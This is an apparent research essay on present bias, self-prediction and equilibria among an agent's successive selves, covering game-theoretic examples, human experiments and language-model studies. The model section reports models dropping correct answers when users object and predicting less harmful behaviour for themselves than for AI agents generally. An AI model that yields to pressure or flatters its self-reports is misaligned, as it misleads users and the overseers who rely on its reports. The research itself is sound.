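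An agent that already knew its own willpower would learn nothing about it from its behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole addressed this in 2004 by assuming imperfect memory. As Dong describes their model, people in a calm state may forget how strong-willed they are. Strong-willed people may then consume too little when tempted, to convince their later selves that they have willpower. A full model also has to explain the resistance rates, which I treat as fixed in my example with 95% and 10%.

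The bright lines in Dong's model of addiction don't require forgetting, because a lapse raises the stock of past consumption. Suppose the consumer's stock is exactly at the line and her behaviour jumps there. She is then indifferent between staying at the line and bingeing. If she consumes slightly too much, her next self starts with a slightly higher stock, finds consumption more tempting and binges, and later selves also consume heavily. Today's self foresees this, so she expects even a small excess to do her a lot of harm.

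The same indifference makes the rule fragile, because even a slight unexpected craving makes bingeing strictly better, and the consumer breaks the rule. A rule of total abstinence can be more robust. After a lapse, no later self can bring the stock back to exactly zero, so the threat of relapse is credible even if the consumer strictly prefers abstinence to bingeing. When she does, a small enough craving generally won't make her lapse. Dong suggests that this may be why over 90% of addiction treatment programmes in the United States are based on abstinence.

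A bright line can also be too strict. Dong finds that if the consumer is patient enough in the long run, there are equilibria in which fear of relapse makes her consume less than she would without present bias. Dong gives anorexia as an example of such compulsion.

### Would later selves carry out the threat?

Some personal rules depend entirely on a threat. In the example with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.3, suppose the agent knows its own will perfectly. Its rule is to resist until it first lapses and then give in forever. Resisting today is worth −0.415 and resisting on all later days adds 0.765, so following the rule is worth 0.35, while a lapse leads to 0. After a lapse, the agent expects to give in on every later day, so it would lose 0.415 by resisting today. The rule is therefore subgame-perfect, unlike the self-distrusting agent's threat to punish itself.

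The selves may still decide to forgive a lapse by restarting the rule the next day. That day's self then gets 0.35 instead of 0, and the later selves gain too. But an agent that foresees forgiveness will prefer to give in today and start the rule tomorrow, which is worth 0.765. Tomorrow's self will reason the same way, so the agent never resists.

Kocherlakota's *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996) proposes a stricter equilibrium concept for agents that can reconsider their plans. Nozawa's *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (2015) describes it as a refinement of subgame perfection for time-inconsistent problems with no final period, and shows how to compute these equilibria when utility is separable over time. Asheim applies one general concept both to a person who reconsiders a plan and to a group that renegotiates an agreement.

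A rule can last even if later selves are free to forgive a lapse, as long as punishment leaves each self as well off as the rule does. Suppose that after a lapse the agent gives in again the next day, and on each day after that it has a 7.8% chance of returning to the rule. A self in the punishment phase then gets a payoff of 0.35, because it doesn't have to resist today and its successors will eventually resist. Restarting the rule at once would also give that self 0.35, so it has no reason to cut the punishment short.

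The punishment still deters the first lapse, which would be worth only 0.315. Today's self cares more about resisting tomorrow than tomorrow's self does, and Krusell and Smith's staircases rely on the same disagreement. Every self would still most like to give in one last time and have its successors resist from tomorrow on. But this is true whether or not there has been a lapse, so a lapse gives the agent no new reason to start afresh.

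Dong's bright lines pass a weak version of this test, which rules out an equilibrium if the selves could switch to another part of it that they all prefer. A Markov equilibrium has only one continuation for each stock, so it passes automatically. The weak test doesn't rule out an equilibrium when the selves would all prefer a different one. Huang and Zhou (2017) point out in *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* that stricter concepts may still leave several equilibria with different values.

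### Deciding on a whole policy

An agent might instead adopt a policy and later follow it because of that earlier decision, without any threat. Philosophers call this resolute choice. An agent that follows updateless decision theory does something similar. With either approach, the borrower in the earlier example would adopt a policy of repaying and so get the loan.

Resolution is easier to justify as a way to select an outcome than as a way to bind a later self. An agent that resolutely keeps its streak gets 1.1 today instead of 0.5, as long as it will stay resolute. But if it resolutely waits for the 15, it gives up something it values at 10 for something it values at 7.5. To do this, it must either care about keeping to its plans or have a decision procedure that its present preferences can't override, which is already a commitment device.

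*Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* (2014) treats a person as a team of short-lived selves. Each self can ask what the person should do over time, as well as what it should do now. In the streak example, the person should keep the streak, and each self benefits if the others reach the same conclusion. In the choice between 10 and 15, the self on day 10 still has to be willing to act for the team.

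The post on identities proposes that a shared identity can coordinate the selves by acting as a focal point, or Schelling point. In game theory, this is an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. In the post's example, being sober has become part of who a recovering alcoholic is, and she expects her later selves to respect that, so she doesn't calculate how one drink would affect her predictions about herself. Relying on an identity would take much less reasoning than working out what each self believes about the next.

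The post offers this as a conjecture, with habit as the simplest case. If an agent does a task every third day, three calendars are equally consistent, and a habit could settle which one it uses. But an identity can also make a bad equilibrium stand out. In one of the post's examples, an agent conforms because it fears punishment by its later selves, and the post describes it as having a paranoid identity. When a later self would gain by departing from the plan, an identity helps only if the agent also minds violating that identity.

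Whether an agent should accept its own forecast is partly an ethical question. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White considers someone who should call his mother but expects to say something hurtful if he does. White thinks he may be right not to call, because managing one's own flaws requires predicting them. But White also describes a man with a windfall who says he will probably gamble it away, treating this as a fact to report although it is his decision.

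White therefore limits how people may use such predictions. If they expect to fail, they shouldn't use that failure as a reason to pursue something they would have to give up if they were stronger or better. An agent that breaks its streak today because it expects to break it tomorrow seems to do this. The limit may also be good advice, since restraint is worthwhile if it has more than a one in nine chance of starting a lasting streak. But if the forecast is certain, today's self loses 0.075 by obeying the limit and achieves nothing.

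### When the power to bind makes an agent worse off

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz gives a case in which an agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) does worse if it can bind its later choice. The agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the open box is empty. The closed box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take only the closed box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor always foresees which option the agent chooses, but not how the coin lands.

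Before the closed box is opened, the agent must bet on whether the predictor correctly predicted how many boxes the agent took. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table shows the total payoff of each plan, averaged over the coin toss for plans that include one.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
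|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet she was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet she was wrong | $125 | $25 |

Suppose the agent makes its two choices separately. If it takes one box, it will be sure that the predictor foresaw this, so it will bet that she was right and get $125. If it took both boxes instead, the contents of the closed box wouldn't change, but the agent's later self would still bet that the predictor was right, lose that bet, and end up with $25. Taking one box is therefore an equilibrium.

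If the agent can bind itself to a whole plan when it chooses its boxes, it can no longer settle on taking one box, because if the closed box contains $100, taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong pays $175. But if it settled on that plan, the predictor would have foreseen it and the agent would lose $25. The only plan that still looks best once the agent expects to follow it is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. The closed box is then equally likely to be full or empty, so the agent gets either $125 or $25, an average of $75.

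Whether the box is full or empty, being able to bind itself never hurts the agent. If the box is full, the bound and unbound agents both expect $125. If it is empty, the bound agent expects $25 and the unbound agent would lose $75. But the bound agent is more likely to face an empty box, because the predictor responds to how the agent will use its extra control. The central bank in the temptation game gained from binding itself because it did so before the public prepared. Here the agent can bind itself only after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty.

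The comparison also depends on the unbound agent picking the best of its equilibria. Taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was right is an equilibrium too, and it pays only $25. An agent that might end up in that equilibrium could be better off with the power to bind itself. The case is a counterexample to the idea that more control always helps, but Schwarz calls this kind of situation unusual, so it isn't a general argument against commitment.

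### Choosing among equilibria on principle

Strotz's consistent planner is supposed to choose the best of the plans that he would actually follow. Huang and Zhou define "best" for stopping problems, where a state changes by chance and the agent decides when to stop and collect a payoff, for instance by selling an asset. They call an equilibrium optimal if it is worth at least as much as every other equilibrium in every state, so that no self would prefer a different one.

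Their results require decreasing impatience, which means that the agent discounts a given delay less steeply when the delay is further away. If d(k) is the weight on a payoff k steps ahead, the condition is

d(j)·d(k) ≤ d(j + k).

Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting both satisfy it. If a hasty equilibrium stops in every state where a patient one does, and in some others, every self does at least as well under the patient one. In the states where only the hasty equilibrium stops, the current self must be willing to wait, or the patient policy wouldn't be an equilibrium. Earlier selves are even more willing, because they discount that further wait less steeply. For example, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a self that can have 10 now or 25 tomorrow values them at 10 and 12.5. The previous day's self values them at 5 and 12.5.

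In discrete time, Huang and Zhou prove that there is exactly one optimal equilibrium if payoffs are bounded and never negative and some continuity conditions hold. In continuous time, stopping immediately in every state is always an equilibrium, because an agent that expects to stop an instant later gains nothing by waiting. Huang and Zhou (2017) prove in *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* that an optimal equilibrium also exists in this setting under stronger conditions. There may be more than one optimal equilibrium, or none if payoffs in the far future can be too large.

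Without decreasing impatience, the selves may disagree about which equilibrium is best. The agent that looks only at the present and next steps can take a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. It gives the present and next steps a weight of 1 and later ones a weight of 0, which violates decreasing impatience. In one of its two equilibria it would take the reward at any odd step, and in the other at any even step. The first self prefers the even equilibrium, where it gets 2/3 instead of 1/2, but the second self, if the reward is still available, prefers the odd one, where it gets 3/4 instead of 2/3.

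Picking the best equilibrium at each step can itself make an agent abandon its plan. In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent chooses whether to press each of two buttons in turn, and a predictor foresees its choices. If the predictor expects it to press only the first button, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. Otherwise, it gets $10 for pressing both and nothing for anything else. The agent can't plan to press only the first button, because it would then prefer to press neither and get $15. Its only equilibrium plan is to press both, for $10. Once it has pressed the first button, it can no longer get the $15, and leaving the second button alone becomes an equilibrium worth $12, so an agent that always picks the best current equilibrium drops its plan. Huang and Zhou require one equilibrium to be best in every state partly to avoid this kind of inconsistency.

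When no equilibrium is best for every self, ranking them requires deciding whose welfare counts. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) reports that behavioural economists usually go by the first self's preferences, and that critics find this unfair to later selves. The alternative is a Pareto test, under which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for some self and worse for none. *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis* (Asheim, 2008) proposes a principle of this kind and concludes that partial naivety makes procrastinators worse off. Caliendo and Findley find that the two criteria agree once the number of selves exceeds a threshold, which can be as low as three.

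The Pareto test often cannot rank the outcomes. In the example of the task done on every third day, the first self prefers day 2, while the self on day 2 prefers day 3. Under a third standard, which ignores present bias, day 1 is best, but no self has preferences without present bias when it chooses.

When an agent rewrites its preferences, the self that does the rewriting gets the outcome it prefers. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent will wait for the 30 if it fixes its weights on Monday, but it will take the 16 if it fixes them on Tuesday, just before it chooses.

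## What has been observed in people and in trained models?

An agent can be in an expectation trap only if it predicts its own later choices, acts on the prediction, and could settle into more than one stable pattern in the same situation. Experiments show that people predict their own behavior with some success and often act on what they expect. Most of the evidence on language models is about prediction, and they predict their own behavior poorly. None of the experiments below tests whether the same situation can lead to more than one stable pattern.

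### How well people predict themselves

In *Learning about One's Self*, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) studied whether people learn about their own present bias. On each of two work dates, 187 participants could complete up to 40 screens of a tedious task, such as moving sliders to set positions. A few days before each date, participants estimated how likely they were to complete at least 20 screens. They also chose an amount of work to commit to, knowing that the commitment had a 5% chance of becoming binding.

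Before the first work date, participants estimated, on average, a 61.4% chance that they would complete at least 20 screens on the second date. After the first date they lowered this estimate to 53.7%, but only 43.6% of them did. They were naive about their present bias, though less so after doing the work once. Before both dates, the share of participants who committed to at least 20 screens was about 15 percentage points higher than the share who completed them.

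Participants interpreted their experience well. Of those who worked hard on the first date, 73.3% also did so on the second, compared with 9% of the others. Given these figures, Bayes' rule would raise a forecast of 61.4% to about 85% after hard work and lower it to about 17% otherwise. Slightly more than half the participants worked hard on the first date, so the average forecast should have fallen to about 54%, which is almost exactly what happened. Participants remained too optimistic because their initial forecasts were too high. In the 2022 journal version, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude that this kind of updating would eliminate naivety in the long run.

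But participants didn't expect to learn so much. Their forecasts improved eight times as much as their initial beliefs implied. As Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann point out, this may weaken the kind of willpower Ainslie describes, because people underestimate how much today's choice reveals about later ones. They would also undervalue testing their own self-control.

### Whether people act on their predictions

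People may predict their own choices well when asked, yet ignore the prediction when they decide. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by Anujit Chakraborty and Chad Kendall in which participants chose how much of a dollar to leave invested in an uncertain project. They then learned how the project was doing and could withdraw their money.

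Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a failing project returns 50 cents on the dollar to people who withdraw and 10 cents to people who don't. Raising the 10 cents to 30 shouldn't affect how much anyone invests, because everyone should withdraw either way. Yet about 60% of participants changed their investment in response to a bad outcome they would never have accepted.

Participants almost always made the right choice at the second step, but seeing themselves do so in 20 or more rounds barely affected how much they invested. In the model that fitted best, people invest as if their later self might make mistakes, and they give too little weight to payoffs they have to imagine. The model explained the behaviour of about 90% of participants.

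If the model is right, these people do act on a self-prediction, but the prediction is wrong. Chakraborty and Kendall's participants saw evidence against their predictions in every round and still didn't use it, whereas the self-distrusting agents discussed earlier never saw such evidence because they never took the risky route. So evidence of one's own competence may not be enough to remove self-distrust.

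Another sign that people act on predictions of their own behavior is that some choose to restrict their future options, which someone who expects to follow his plan has no reason to do. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2001), 28 students chose their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. There was no benefit to handing a paper in early, and the instructor encouraged the students to choose the last day of the course for all three. Only eight did so, and the average deadline for the first paper was almost 33 days before the end of the course.

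Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people would choose to restrict access to their own savings. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank, then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a target date or amount. Of those 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened one. According to a summary, *Ashraf, Karlan, and Yin (2006), on Commitment Savings Accounts* (2015), the account had no advantage besides this restriction, so these clients probably expected to spend the money otherwise. The refusals are harder to interpret, because the other clients may have been unaware of their present bias, had none, or worried about needing their money in an emergency.

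A commitment device may not work even when people want one. In a proofreading experiment with 60 people, Ariely and Wertenbroch asked each participant to find errors in three texts over three weeks. Participants with evenly spaced deadlines found 136.1 errors on average, those who set their own deadlines found 103.5, and those with a single final deadline found 69.6. But *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) reports that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance when researchers repeated the experiment.

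According to a 2024 manuscript of the replication, 51 of the 120 participants never submitted even the first text, whereas everyone in the original data completed all three. Of the 40 participants who could set their own deadlines, 37 did so for the first two texts. The replication therefore casts doubt on the benefit of deadlines but not on people's willingness to set them. That willingness is only indirect evidence of self-prediction, because some participants may just have thought setting deadlines was good practice.

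People may also use a forecast as a commitment, by stating a high figure and then trying to meet it. To test this, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann collected participants' forecasts and then chose at random whose pay would depend on them. Those participants worked no harder than the others, so they don't seem to have used their forecasts as commitments.

None of these experiments shows that the same person could have settled into a different pattern. The gap between 73.3% and 9% in Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's data could arise because some participants had come to expect hard work of themselves and others hadn't, or because some disliked the task more. The melioration experiments discussed earlier don't settle the question either, since participants may have misunderstood how their choices affected later rewards.

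### How well language models predict themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-prediction in six small and medium-sized language models and three of the most advanced ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the advanced models with and without a reasoning step, which made 12 versions in total. One of their nine behaviour tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, with a separate rate for each exam subject.

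Each model predicted its rates, and the table gives the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, averaged across models and tests. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing its record in other cases | 0.19 |
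| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models predicted behaviour better when they had more information, but not when they were asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. When a model had seen the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mainly have a theory of how AI assistants behave. When the models had only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

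A lack of differences between models can explain only part of these results. On a test of knowledge, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, so there was little self-knowledge to find. But on some tests of agents working with tools, the figure was about 97%. The most advanced models did not predict themselves detectably better than the smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

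Training can improve narrow kinds of self-prediction. Binder and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model could learn to predict properties of its own answer to a single prompt. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

They also trained four models on records of how often each had agreed with statements. The models became better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before the training. Gemma-4-31B's tendency changed little, and its predictions almost matched its behaviour after one round of training. Llama-3.3-70B's tendency changed about five times as much.

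Further training on the new behaviour could change it again. This resembles the updates discussed earlier, in which each new prediction produces a new best response, but the cause is different. A language model uses the same parameters to predict and to act, so training its predictions can change its actions even if it doesn't consider its forecast when choosing what to do.

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast their own behaviour, but didn't test whether models carry out plans they have announced. Their method assumes that asking a model for a forecast doesn't influence its behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for measuring self-knowledge, but an expectation trap depends on that influence.

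### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Researchers have also given language models the kinds of questions psychologists use to measure people's patience. In a common formula, a reward t days away has the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means more impatience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found values of k below 0.005 for the models they tested, compared with about 0.013 for people. A reward 100 days away would keep more than two-thirds of its value for these models, but about 43% for people.

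These preferences are too unstable to treat as fixed weights. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between money today and a larger amount later. Most didn't show the expected pattern of choosing to wait more often as the delay gets shorter or the extra money increases.

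Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take deadlines into account. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. The deadline was between one and five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Only some of the most advanced of the 30 models tested chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

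Even a stable human-like pattern in a model's choices could be imitation. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model that had to explain why it had switched from a sooner reward to a later one referred to how humans value immediate rewards. Another answer mentioned that people often discount hyperbolically. These explanations may not reveal what caused the model's answers, but they show that it had descriptions of human behaviour to draw on.

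A model can give human-like answers to questions about money without predicting what it will do later, because each question involves a single choice that the model can't undo later. To act on a prediction of its own behavior, the model would need a task where the value of its present action depends on its later actions, and it would have to choose differently when it predicts different later actions.

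### Why behaviour alone rarely settles the matter

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study how much an observer could learn this way with unlimited data. In their example, an agent can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (+30). The agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

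At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A committed agent buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated one never buys it. But an agent that doesn't discount and gets a benefit of only 10 from exercise would never buy it either. So an observer who sees someone stay away from the gym can't tell whether that person would benefit from a commitment device or doesn't gain much from exercise.

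The ambiguity can remain even if the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts. Suppose an agent gives tomorrow's rewards a weight of 0.5 and turns down an action to get a reward of 2 today. The action might have brought a reward of −4 today and 10 tomorrow, or 1 today and nothing tomorrow. The agent values both at 1, so it behaves the same way in either case. If it gave tomorrow a weight of 0.9, it would take the first version, which would be worth 5, but still turn down the second, which would be worth 1.

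Observing the agent tomorrow may not help, because it may get the 10 whatever it does then. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for agents that are more likely to choose an action the better it is, in tasks with a limited number of steps. In nearly all such tasks, the observer can't determine what the agent would do if it gave the next step a different weight relative to the present.

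When there are several equilibria, the observer also has to know which one the agent expects. Skalse and Abate prove that a sophisticated agent with hyperbolic discounting can have two self-consistent policies with different values in the same task. Their theorems about inference assume one particular policy, in which the agent chooses among tied actions with equal probability, so they don't cover uncertainty about which equilibrium the agent is in.

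In the streak example, an agent with β = 0.5 that expects to break its streak leaves the same record as an agent with β = 0.1, which breaks its streak whatever it expects. The first agent would keep its streak if it expected to, but an observer who saw only the records could wrongly attribute the break to its preferences rather than to a bad equilibrium.

### Changing only the forecast

An experimenter could tell them apart by giving identical copies of an agent the same task and changing only their initial self-forecasts. In the streak example, some copies would expect to keep the streak with probability 0.9 each day, and others with probability 0.1. If β is 0.5, the first group should keep the streak and the second should break it. If β is 0.1, both groups should break it, and if the agent has no present bias, both should keep it.

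The experimenter could then give every copy a series of new streaks and let each one forecast from its own record. If the two groups continued to behave differently, the same agent would have more than one stable pattern of behavior on the task. If they came to behave alike, the initial forecast would have had only a temporary effect.

None of the language-model studies described above ran such a test. Eshwar and colleagues came close with a simpler learning program that managed a shop and reached three different equilibria over repeated runs. But those runs also differed in the random experience the program learned from, so they don't isolate the effect of the initial forecast.

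It would be difficult to change a language model's forecast without changing anything else. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that training the model to make a different forecast could also change its preferences. It might be safer to put the forecast in the prompt and check that the model's choices between sooner and later rewards stay the same. An experimenter could also do the reverse, using Rios-Sialer and colleagues' method to change a model's patience while leaving its stated forecast unchanged. They multiplied Qwen3-4B's odds of preferring a long-term option by about 3.4 by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity.

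A model might also treat the forecast as a hint about what it should do. On the known last day of a streak, breaking the streak is better whatever the agent predicts, so if the forecast still changed the model's choice, the model would be treating it as a hint.

The task that the agent must do exactly once is a stronger test, because there the forecast should have the opposite effect. With the costs used earlier, an agent that expects to do the task with probability 0.8 on each later day should wait, since it counts waiting as a cost of 7.5 and acting now as 10. If it expects a probability of only 0.2, it counts waiting as 15 and should act at once. A model that merely copied its forecast would act more often after the high forecast than after the low one.
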